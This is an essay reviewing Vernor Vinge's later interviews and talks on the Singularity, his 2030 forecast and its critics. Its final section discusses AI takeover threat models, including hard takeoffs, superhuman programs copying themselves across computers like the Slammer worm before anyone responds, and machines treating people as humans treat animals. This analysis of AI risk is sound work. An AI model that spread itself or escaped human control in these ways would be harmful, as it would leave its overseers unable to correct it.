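# Vernor Vinge's later interviews and talks on the singularity and AI risk

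## Vinge's idea of the singularity and the record of his later appearances

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer who named the Technological Singularity. He meant the use of technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, after which humans would no longer be able to understand events. He first used the term in 1982, argued for the idea at length in 1993, and spent much of his retirement explaining it to programmers, librarians, AI researchers and science fiction fans.

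Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time, according to *Vernor Vinge* (2008), an interview in the science fiction trade magazine Locus. Three of his novels (*A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End*) and two of his novellas won Hugo Awards, the best-known prize in science fiction. He died of Parkinson's disease on March 20, 2024, aged 79, as Locus reported in *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024). His New York Times obituary, *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79* (Sandomir, 2024), also credited him with an early glimpse of cyberspace in a 1980s novella. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, Vinge said that his mathematical training did not specially qualify him to draw conclusions about the future.

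### The 1993 essay

Most of what Vinge said later goes back to *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended." Later in the paper, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making this sort of claim for thirty years, and he wanted a forecast whose deadline would not keep moving. The thirty-year forecast, which ran out in 2023, was for the means to create superhuman intelligence, while the 2005–2030 range, which he kept repeating in interviews, was for its actual creation.

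Vinge's argument for an abrupt change starts with how fast different creatures can try things out. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because a new trait has to be tested in the real world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap with humans as large as the one between humans and animals. Those machines could also help build more intelligent ones, so each step might take less time than the one before.

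The British statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion." Vinge thought Good had the essence right but had avoided the worst consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The word "singularity" was also older than Vinge's use of it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann applied it to the ever-accelerating progress of technology. Vinge thought that even very rapid invention was not a Singularity without superhuman minds. In their absence, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed." *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, includes a 2008 conversation in which he still held this view, saying that progress too fast for people to understand probably won't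 appear unless something smarter than humans does.

### Why the aftermath should be unknowable

Vinge (2007) gave his most careful definition in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. He wrote that people could fairly soon create, or become, "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension." The word "become" means that the definition covers enhanced humans as well as machines. Because the creatures must surpass humans in "every" dimension, a system that beats all mathematicians and programmers but falls short of people in some other kind of thinking would not qualify.

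The name itself leads some readers to expect a curve shooting up to infinity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, ruled that out. In mathematics, he noted, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and nothing there need become infinite. In physics it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. He wanted both senses. (He also offered a third gloss, "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism," with a smiley.)

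Vinge (2012), in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit, said that the world after superhuman intelligence would be not just hard to predict but unintelligible, even if a friend could somehow go there and report back. He explained the difference in a *Wired* podcast interview, printed in *Lightspeed* as *Vernor Vinge*. If Mark Twain came to the twenty-first century in a time machine, he would be up to speed in a day or two and would probably have a very good time, but there would be no way to begin explaining it to a goldfish. The goldfish, unlike Twain, lacks the kind of mind that could use the information.

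This illustrates the claim but doesn't show why people would be like the goldfish rather than like Twain. Humans have language and general reasoning, which a goldfish lacks, and a patient superhuman teacher might be able to explain a lot to us. Vinge came closest to addressing this in the 1993 essay, where he distinguished "weak" from "strong" superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs faster, while a strongly superhuman one differs in kind. To show that speed cannot make up such a difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after living through a thousand years as a dog. If the first superhuman systems are only weakly so, Twain is the better comparison, and people could understand what the systems had done given enough time. The unknowability argument needs the strong version, but Vinge admitted that it was hard to say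 what that would be like, and wrote of the months after the singularity that "I have only analogies to point to."

The roboticist Hans Moravec raised a different objection with Vinge in 1982. He said that someone whose own intelligence rose along with the machines' would find the change smooth and perfectly clear, and that he intended to keep pace in this way himself. Vinge largely conceded the point, telling Orban that unintelligibility might be "a moot point" if people became smarter on the way. This leaves the narrower claim that the later world would be unintelligible to unenhanced people like his listeners.

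Vinge applied this unknowability only to the period after the singularity. In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, an interview with Ottinger (2011), he called the consequences "essentially unknowable" but said that "The runup to the event is not unknowable." Vinge (2010), in notes for a conference on applied AI, made the same distinction, writing that nobody had learned anything more about the world after the singularity, though they might have learned something about the approach to it. Most of his later remarks concern the approach, when he thought people could still influence the outcome. He did not always keep to this distinction, and told Richard Marshall in an interview for the online magazine *3:AM* that the Singularity "would probably be a very good thing for humanity."

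Marshall also asked whether the Singularity might have happened last Tuesday without anyone noticing, much as ants fail to notice people. Vinge expected it to be "strikingly evident," very likely with physical effects and technical breakthroughs that no ordinary human understood. He said that if claims of an "Invisible Singularity" rose over the long term, they would probably come from enthusiasts defending themselves because no Singularity had come. He therefore thought people could recognize the aftermath even though they could not understand it.

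### Five paths

Vinge never tied the Singularity to AI alone. In the *3:AM* interview he separated it into five "trajectories":

- Artificial intelligence: people create superhuman intelligence in computers.
- Intelligence amplification (IA): people raise their own intelligence by joining themselves closely to computers, through better and better interfaces.
- Biomedical improvement: people raise their intelligence by improving the brain itself.
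- The Internet: humanity and the machines, databases and software of the network together become a superhuman being.
- Digital Gaia: the networked processors embedded in ordinary objects together become a superhuman being, so that, as he put it, reality "wakes up."

Vinge explained the last of these, Digital Gaia, by asking the Singularity Summit audience to imagine a microprocessor in every artifact. No single device is especially smart, but each can identify and locate itself and communicate with others a few meters away. Each may also have sensors and even ways of acting on its surroundings. He guessed that the world was about five percent of the way there in 2012. On the podcast he called Digital Gaia the most alien of the possibilities, because if the world woke up, a lot of common sense about it would no longer be valid.

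He told Marshall that Digital Gaia had not been on his 1993 list, though he had mentioned the possibility in passing. The essay lists only the other four, and elsewhere has one sentence about embedded systems, in which it seems "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened." By April 2005 the idea was on the list. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), given to a computing conference, includes distributed systems of embedded processors and the line "The physical world awakes." Other entries also changed. Later that year he put bioscience under IA, and in 2010 he left it out. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, McCauley (2009) asked whether the world was on track, and Vinge spoke of "four or five different paths."

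Vinge expected the five paths to the singularity to mix, and separated them because that made them easier to track. Three of them (intelligence amplification, biomedicine and the Internet) keep people involved, which is why he found them attractive. The breadth of the list matters more than the exact count, because checking his forecast only against the progress of AI models is a narrower test than the one he set.

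### The later appearances

The best evidence of Vinge's wording is the set of notes he posted on his university web pages for talks in 2005, 2007 and 2010, but these are terse slides. The USENIX notes, for example, include the line "What if: AI (Artificial intelligence) research succeeds?" without indicating how likely he thought that was. In the same talk, Vinge presented the Singularity as one of four scenarios chosen to mark out extremes, so a bullet point from it may be a prompt for discussion rather than a prediction. The notes also don't always match what he said at the time. Those for the Long Now talk of February 2007 include a remark he added a year later. He reused the definition with "every intellectual and creative dimension" in the 2010 notes and in those that Vinge (2011) prepared for a librarians' meeting. The repetition is good evidence of a settled view, but it counts as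 only one statement.

A full transcript includes the reasoning that slides leave out, along with the jokes and audience questions. The Singularity Summit talk has one, and its argument is easy to follow, but names and technical terms need checking. The errors are easy to spot, such as "David Grinn" for the novelist David Brin and "Carl Schrader" for Karl Schroeder. A transcript also preserves any mistakes in the speaker's memory. When Vinge told Orban the Moravec story in 2008, he said Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity." In the version Vinge told at the Summit four years later, Moravec said he didn't mind the word. Both versions include the curve Moravec meant to ride.

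The printed interviews were produced in different ways. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, published in May 2007, was conducted partly by email in the weeks after a 2006 conference, so some answers were written rather than spoken, and they are older than the issue. The 2008 *Locus* interview consists of excerpts with the questions removed. Vinge proofread the transcript, so the wording is reliable, but the excerpts are mostly about his novels. That he says little about the Singularity in them does not show that he had lost interest in it.

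Summaries and headlines are the weakest evidence of what Vinge said. According to Orban's introduction, the two men agreed that technologists must explain AI's potential impact to policymakers and the public. In the edited transcript, however, Orban makes that point in a question, and Vinge responds by discussing the futility of suppressing a technology. According to the headline of Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, an interview for the site io9, Vinge called the event "very obvious." The phrase is not in the printed answers, but the interviewer had also asked him three questions about the Singularity in a separate video. His use of "strikingly evident" in *3:AM* confirms that he held this view. The page accompanying *Vernor Vinge*, Danaylov's (2011) podcast interview of over an hour, lists only the topics, so Vinge's answers are available only in the recording.

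The remaining two main appearances are the *Wired* interview, which Kirtley (2012) dates to March 2012 in *Wired's Geek's Guide to the Galaxy Podcast Interviews Vernor Vinge*, and a 2012 talk on group minds at Singularity University, which Vinge lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Vinge uses the term "group minds" for many people working through computer networks so effectively that together they solve problems no individual could.

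| Date | Venue | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | *Strange Horizons* | Printed interview | Blaschke |
| April 2005 | USENIX | His own slide notes | Vinge |
| September 2005 | Accelerating Change | His own slide notes | Vinge |
| February 2007 | Long Now Foundation | His own slide notes | Vinge |
| May 2007 | *Reason* | Printed interview, partly by email | Reason |
| March 2008 | Conversation with David Orban | Edited transcript and summary | Orban |
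| December 2008 | *Locus* | Edited excerpts | Locus |
| October 2009 | Norwescon newsletter | Printed interview | McCauley |
| July 2010 | IAAI-10 | His own slide notes | Vinge |
| April 2011 | Singularity Weblog | Recording, with host's summary | Danaylov |
| August 2011 | Tor.com | Printed interview | Ottinger |
| 2011 | io9 | Printed interview and separate video | Gizmodo |
| March 2012 | *Wired* podcast, printed in *Lightspeed* | Recording and printed interview | Lightspeed |
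| Summer 2012 | Singularity University | Talk on video | Vinge |
| 2012 | Singularity Summit | Full transcript | Vinge |

The *3:AM* interview is undated, but it probably took place in late 2011 or 2012, because Vinge calls *The Children of the Sky*, published in October 2011, his most recent novel and speaks of the web series *H+* as still to come. Mark Pesce interviewed him in 2019 for the podcast *The Next Billion Seconds*. It was one of the last interviews Vinge gave, and the goldfish came up again.

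## When he expected superhuman intelligence, and why it might not come

Vinge gave the same dates for the Singularity, 2005 to 2030, for at least seventeen years, though he came to attach a condition to them. In 2003 he added comments to his 1993 essay, calling the range still reasonable. A later anthology printed the annotated text as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). When Reason asked whether the world was on track, he answered "I think so." He stood by his claim that a Singularity before 2005 would surprise him and kept 2030 as the end of the range. In spring 2009 he told the transhumanist magazine *h+* that he'd "personally be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030," a remark quoted in Reason's *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity and the End of Humanity*. Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that his friends kept asking "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" and that he still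 gave them the same range.

Vinge's forecast assumed that civilization would stay intact. In June 2008, writing in *The Singularity*, a special report by Zorpette, Horgan and others in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he stood by 2030 "assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes." In October 2009 he formally amended his timeline, telling McCauley that it should exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war. A war that ended AI research in 2028 would therefore not prove his forecast wrong.

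The possibility of a catastrophe lowers the overall chance of superhuman intelligence by 2030. Vinge gave no percentages, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that a catastrophe prevents superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030, and a 90% chance that it arrives by then if there is no such catastrophe. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. That person could honestly repeat Vinge's amended forecast and still see a 28% chance that superhuman intelligence doesn't arrive by then.

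His other stock phrase, that the Singularity was the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome," is weaker still, because the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability well below one half. For example, if catastrophe had a 40% chance, the Singularity 25%, and three other peaceful futures 15%, 10% and 10%, the Singularity would be the most likely non-catastrophic outcome with a one in four chance. Vinge seems to have meant it this way, since in September 2005 he used the phrase in the same sentence as an admission that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing." Someone who would be surprised not to see the Singularity by 2030 must be more confident than that, at least about a world without catastrophes, so his forecast is better judged by the "surprised" sentence.

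Editors and interviewers often made him sound more definite, or changed the date. IT World Canada ran a 2007 interview by the news service IDG under the headline *AI will surpass human intelligence after 2020*, but the year 2020 appears nowhere in his printed answers. His wording was "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome of the next few decades." Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) turned the *h+* remark into a flat prediction. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* went furthest, attributing to him a "near-term certainty" that would arrive by 2023, or by 2030 "at the absolute latest." *The Singularity and schools*, an interview from around 2012, also includes "by 2030," but the interviewer, the education futurist John Moravec, said it. Vinge said, "I'm still where I was in my 1993 essay," and added that no computer yet had human-level intelligence and that he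 thought one would.

### Why he thought it likely

In 1993 Vinge based his thirty-year forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. To turn that trend into a date for machine intelligence, he also needed to know how much computing a brain does, and he relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec for that estimate.

Moravec started from the retina because it does a job that robot vision programs also do. Moravec (1998) explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions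 per second.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much per gram as the retina does, and that programmers could reproduce its work as efficiently. Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he says that in the 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got about 10^12 per second, a hundred times less than his later figure. Horgan, a science journalist and a critic of the idea, counted synapses for *Spectrum* and got 10^16, a hundred times more than Moravec's later figure.

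These gaps matter less if hardware keeps improving exponentially. If computing power doubles every 18 months to two years (the usual statement of Moore's Law), a hundredfold error takes fewer than seven doublings to make up, or ten to thirteen years. An end to the doubling would throw the forecast off far more than a poor estimate of the brain's computing power.

Hardware progress stayed close to the predicted schedule. Moravec had projected in 1988 that computers with roughly human levels of power would exist by 2010, and in the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) he expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. At the 2010 conference Vinge noted that computing had reached petaflops, or 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and that Moravec's forecast still seemed on track. A petaflop is about ten times Moravec's figure for the brain,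 though the units are not quite the same.

Vinge didn't think hardware would be enough. He told Reason that connecting the parts for the first time would probably take "mucho human genius," and that hardware equal to the brain's was only a reason for more optimism. In the 1993 essay, he had expected so many false starts with the software that thinking machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

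His remaining argument was that there were many different paths to superhuman intelligence. At the 2010 conference he called this one of the strongest reasons to expect a Singularity, and said that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on the paths, many without knowing it. But Vinge had written in 1993 that three of his four original paths depended on better hardware, and his later comments on the essay added that the fourth, biology, depended on it indirectly. A hardware stall would therefore hurt all four at once. If each path had a 30% chance of success, an invented figure, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 76% if they were independent, but their shared dependence on hardware makes it lower.

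Vinge's range of paths to superhuman intelligence is better protection against backing the wrong kind of research. In 2009 he told McCauley that "Pure AI has been in eclipse" while networked embedded systems were "going like gangbusters," although he thought the supercomputers of the next decade might produce surprises. AI has since become the obvious front-runner, but his forecast didn't depend on picking it.

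### Why it might never come

Reason also asked what could prevent the Singularity, and Vinge ranked three answers by likelihood. The most likely was physical disasters, above all nuclear war. The second was that people might never learn to organize powerful hardware into a mind. The least likely was that the brain might be a far better computer than Moravec thought.

That last possibility concerns what happens inside a neuron. Moravec's method treats nerve tissue as doing roughly the work of a vision program, but Vinge said one could argue that a single neuron is much more capable than a microprocessor. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, which is close to Vinge's own range. A minority suspected that computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Closing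 that gap would take about 33 doublings of computing power, or 50 to 66 years, and would move the crossover to the middle of the twenty-first century. Vinge told Reason that the question was how much of the activity in a cell the brain needs for its overall behavior.

By 2003 he considered software the strongest argument against a Singularity. He summed up the argument in a "semi-whimsical" formula, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law," in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness, or E = k log H, where k is a constant. With base-2 logarithms, hardware of 2^20 units (about a million) allows an effectiveness of 20k, and hardware of 2^30 units (about a billion) allows 30k, so a 1,024-fold improvement in hardware raises effectiveness only 1.5-fold. Another 1,024-fold improvement, to 2^40 units, would raise it by only a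 third.

Under this law, each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount to what software can do. If hardware doubled every two years, software would improve at a constant rate, with no runaway growth. The exact ratio means little because it depends on the units. If the hardware started at 2^10 units, the same 1,024-fold growth would double the effectiveness. Vinge also never said how to measure effectiveness, and offered no evidence for the law beyond the general experience of programmers.

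In his 2007 Long Now talk, Vinge described such a world and called its early years the "Age of Failed Dreams." Creating software remains a job for software engineers. Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that they have to be abandoned. Total automation also fails. He noted that human controllers occasionally run aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen planes to the same point at once.

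The failures then affect hardware too. People don't want faster computers they can't use, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's Law ends with no physical barrier in sight. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it relied on new generations of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving longest. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases they can't properly use. In 2040, nerds wander around old people's homes asking "where's the Singularity?"

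Vinge sketched three long-run futures for a world like this:

- A Return to MADness: environmental stress pushes countries back into a nuclear standoff, and a war on one "bad afternoon" leads eventually to extinction.
- The Golden Age: population settles at around three billion, and education and communication bring a long, tolerant peace.
- The Wheel of Time: disasters repeatedly knock civilization down, and it repeatedly recovers.

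Vinge thought the Wheel of Time was the most probable of the three. He found it reasonable to think that, even without a Singularity, the species would eventually become something greater, perhaps in 20,000 or 50,000 years. The Age of Failed Dreams would therefore show that his date was wrong but would not disprove his belief that humans will have successors.

### Extrapolation and the "Rapture of the Nerds"

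In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), an article in the same *Spectrum* report, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann denied that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in those years. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime had mattered much less. Even if progress had sped up, he considered it "simple-minded" to extend the curve indefinitely. Moore's Law had held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep to it, and the industry itself expected to reach physical limits. Enthusiasts applied the same curve to fields where nothing guaranteed it. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and some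 concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending those bits took great concentration, and that extending the curve would not remove that need.

In the same report, Vinge conceded that "using trends for outright forecasting is asking for embarrassment." He claimed only that a couple of trends "at least raise the possibility" of a Singularity. These were life's very long tendency toward greater complexity and the growth of computer hardware. He had given programmers the same advice in 2005, when the first rule in his list of defenses against "Futurology Foolishness" was "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated."

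This concession weakens his date more than his general idea. Vinge had got 2030 from a trend, and if that trend only suggests a Singularity is possible, it doesn't justify being surprised if none has happened by 2031. Nordmann's point about his grandmother is less of a problem for Vinge, whose argument depended on someone building a mind better than a human one, not on everyday life changing faster and faster. The two men largely agreed that money kept Moore's Law going. Vinge expected it to continue only as long as demand did and programmers could exploit it, and the Age of Failed Dreams is his account of what happens when they can't.

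The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another contributor, suggested that some essential part of intelligence might not be computation at all. Vinge admitted that this "could be a showstopper," but replied that the research leading to a Singularity was much broader than formal computation. Borrowing an image from the economist Robin Hanson, he compared the tasks that only humans can do to land in rising water, which had shrunk from a continent to an archipelago by the end of the 1900s. He asked skeptics whether any of the islands was safe.

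Other critics thought the idea was a religion. Zorpette and Horgan both compared it to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. Zorpette only passed on the nickname "the rapture of the geeks," but Horgan made the comparison seriously, calling the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision." Vinge responded with some amusement at the 2010 conference. He said that if Digital Gaia, his idea of a world of networked objects waking up, resembled any religion, it was animism, the belief that ordinary things have spirits, and that extreme virtual reality resembled another religion. There were "religious analogies in all directions," he said, mainly because technology had begun to bear on the deepest questions about mind.

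Vinge's answer to the comparison with religion is fair, since almost any large claim about minds and the future will resemble some religion. But it doesn't address the suspicion behind the comparison, that people believe in the Singularity because they want to live forever. His better defense is that he had named a year and listed signs that would show he was wrong.

### The forecast in December 2026

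In a commentary for Edge, a website of essays on science, fellow science fiction writer Bruce Sterling wrote of the Singularity that "all the symptoms are absent." He argued that hardware was not advancing uncontrollably, machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s, and a Singularity had no business model. Machine self-awareness is still an open question, but his other points need revising. Companies now sell powerful AI systems, and according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they increasingly use those systems to build the next ones.

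The symptoms of the Age of Failed Dreams, in which people get less and less out of better hardware, have not appeared either. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported nearly the opposite in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning that researchers have found ways to get much more out of the same amount of computing. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Hardware is still in demand, since Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

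This is a company's account of its own models, but outside testers also see fast improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for the evaluation nonprofit METR that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. None of this strictly refutes Murphy's Counterpoint, which limits the best software possible on given hardware, because programs may have been so far below that limit that they could improve enormously without reaching it. But the evidence does contradict the stagnation that Vinge thought would follow.

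Vinge had also pointed to the way out of the software problem. In 2003 he said to watch for progress with large software projects and in applying biological models to massively parallel systems. Two years later he told programmers that hardware might at last be good enough for neural nets, and listed "Programming as an exercise in training/teaching" among the methods to come. Developers now make language models in roughly this way, training them on huge amounts of text and then by trial and error.

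He was probably right, too, that thinking machines would need more than a brain's worth of hardware. A computer with exactly the power that Moravec assigned to the brain would need about 32,000 years to carry out 10^26 operations. (Moravec counted instructions rather than arithmetic operations, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Less public evidence exists about the runaway itself, in which machines build better machines at an increasing pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can see that AI is helping to build AI, but not how close this is to what Vinge described.

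The Singularity has not happened by Vinge's own definition, which requires superiority to humans in every kind of thinking. Even an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis does not qualify on that achievement alone. He also expected the event to be unmistakable, as Gizmodo's headline put it, but well-informed people still disagree about when it will come. His claim that the *means* would exist by 2023 is harder to judge. If developers reach superhuman intelligence in the next few years by improving the methods they already had in 2023, he could reasonably claim to have been right about that.

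Vinge's range has four years left, ending in 2030, and current forecasts fall on both sides of that date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Even the new forecast leaves little time, because Vinge predicted minds that surpass people rather than match them. In a debate Patel published that November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, a decade after Vinge's range ends.

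Neither forecast is for exactly the event Vinge had in mind, and Erdil's 20% leaves out the last two years of the range. But they are close enough to show that serious people now defend 2030 as a date, which few of the contributors to the 2008 *Spectrum* report would have expected. Vinge's stronger claim, that he would be *surprised* if it took longer, still looks overconfident, because on present evidence a Singularity in 2035 would not be surprising. It would be late by his standard, since there has so far been no catastrophe to excuse a delay.

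## The dangers he saw in superhuman AI

### Soft and hard takeoffs

Vinge thought the danger of the Singularity depended largely on how quickly it happened. In notes for the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) described two extremes. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may never agree on exactly when it began or ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one.

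He listed three ways a hard takeoff might start: as a side effect of a random, innocent experiment, as a marketing coup (perhaps an inadvertent one), or as the chaotic climax of a military arms race. In 2008 he described a more deliberate version of the first for *IEEE Spectrum*, in which researchers try one variation of their theory after another until an experiment finally works, and the result transforms the world within hours. The arms race worried him for years. He told Ottinger that a Singularity that grew out of one "would likely be bad news," and he told Marshall that it might determine whether most of his five paths led to a hard or soft takeoff.

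Vinge compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. People may know that a slope is unstable without knowing when it will give way, and once it does, they have no time to act. He therefore thought a hard takeoff was "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves." A soft takeoff, he wrote in his 2005 USENIX notes, would at least leave "time to create good feeling with the new entities."

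Planning would not be easy even with more time. Vinge told Orban that nobody knew what the most dangerous things were, because nobody could see the web of cause and effect that made something dangerous at a particular moment. He feared that this uncertainty would paralyze some people and turn others into "fanatical suppressionists." Later that year he told Locus that the writer Nassim Taleb was right to separate a world where ordinary statistics work from "Extremistan," where surprises can be unboundedly deadly or good. Vinge said that the more intelligence is at play, the deeper people are in Extremistan.

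It is less clear how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. One heading in the Accelerating Change notes refers to reasons for granting it "plausibility -- even likelihood," but no reasons follow. By 2008 he was more cautious. He told Orban that most of his friends who discussed the Singularity found such speed "terribly unlikely." He said he found it less implausible than they did, but added, "I'm not saying that's the way it's going to be." According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he had written that the Singularity "will probably be" a hard takeoff. In the passage Gizmodo quoted, though, "probably" describes how a hard takeoff would begin, and Vinge then defended only its "possibility." He took the possibility seriously because it was frightening, but never made it his main forecast.

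### The animals and the worm

Vinge had two analogies for a hard takeoff. The first was the rise of humans among the animals. He told Orban that even Paleolithic humans must have looked "preternaturally fast" to the local wildlife. One species can adapt to hunt another only through natural selection, whereas people could work out a new way to hunt. Something smarter than people might have a similar speed advantage over them.

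This analogy alone supports a fast change, but not one that takes Vinge's 100 hours. Vinge told Lightspeed that humanity had "wandered around for tens of thousands of years" because it had no idea what was possible. In 1993 he said that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. If the human rise took 50,000 years and superhuman minds were in turn 1,000 times faster than people, a comparable rise would take them 50 years, which is a soft takeoff. To do it in 100 hours, they would have to be more than four million times faster than people. They would not have to repeat the whole climb, though, because they would start with factories, laboratories and a worldwide network.

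The analogy also concerns what a superior mind can do once it exists. Human brains changed little while people were spreading across the world, so human success is little evidence of how fast a mind can redesign itself. The analogy is more useful for understanding what happened to the animals, because a change that took thousands of years was still too fast for creatures that adapt by natural selection. Similarly, a takeoff of several years might count as soft and still be too fast for governments that need a decade to agree on a treaty.

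His second analogy was Slammer, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that spread across the Internet in January 2003. He told Orban he remembered it reaching nearly all its accessible targets within about 20 minutes. It actually spread faster than that. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds.

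At that rate, a single copy could have reached 75,000 machines in under two and a half minutes. The spread took longer because copies were sent to machines that were already infected or immune, and they clogged the network they were using. Many sites began blocking the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could, even though Microsoft had released a patch months before.

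Fast copying does not show that intelligence could grow fast. The Slammer worm was a 376-byte program that made identical copies of itself. Moore and colleagues explained that mistakes in its code for picking random addresses to attack meant a single copy could reach only part of the Internet. Those mistakes were still in every one of the tens of thousands of copies. A program that improves itself has to find such flaws, work out fixes and test them, and copying quickly does not accomplish any of those steps.

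The worm is better evidence for what might happen after someone created a superhuman program. If the program could run on ordinary computers, it might spread to a great many of them before anyone could respond. The copies could then share the research needed to improve the next version, as long as the work could be divided and did not have to wait for slow experiments. This is roughly the "rapid bootstrap" that Vinge described to Orban.

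Training is one of the slow steps in developing AI today. Most of the 2026 Claude models needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. A run of that size would take 100 hours on about 280,000 of the petaflop computers that Vinge mentioned in 2010, and a run a tenth as large would still take 10 hours. A hard takeoff would leave time for few such runs, so it would probably have to come from a run that went unexpectedly well, from much more efficient training, or from improvements that needed no new training. The first possibility resembles the laboratory accident Vinge described in *Spectrum*.

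### What machine minds might be like

In 2007 an interviewer for IT World Canada asked Vinge how people could be certain about the conscience of intelligent machines. He replied, "The hope and the peril is that these creatures would be our 'mind children'," a phrase that was also the title of a Hans Moravec book. He said that, as with any child, nobody could be sure how moral they would grow up to be, but he saw "good reason for hope." The peril was that they would be much more powerful than natural children.

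He did not say what the good reason was, and the comparison to raising a child expresses hope more than it explains why the upbringing would work. Parents can usually expect a child to become a tolerable adult because the child inherits a human brain, with human attachments and fears, and because the parents are stronger for many years. A machine might learn much from people without inheriting any of those traits, and in a hard takeoff it would surpass them within days.

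Two years earlier, Vinge made a darker comparison in the USENIX notes: "Nightmare analogies -- our treatment of animals." He wasn't offering it as a forecast, since it was on a slide about the world after the Singularity, which he introduced by comparing himself to a tadpole speculating on wetlands management. But the analogy shows how unequal power can be dangerous even without malice. People mostly don't hate the animals they farm or the ones whose habitat they build on. They want the meat and the land, and the animals can't stop them. On the same slide he wrote that there would very likely still be "plenty of unpleasant jobs" for creatures of about human intelligence. He cited his novella *The Cookie Monster*, in which office workers discover that they are simulations, which suggests that the victims of superhuman minds might include lesser artificial minds.

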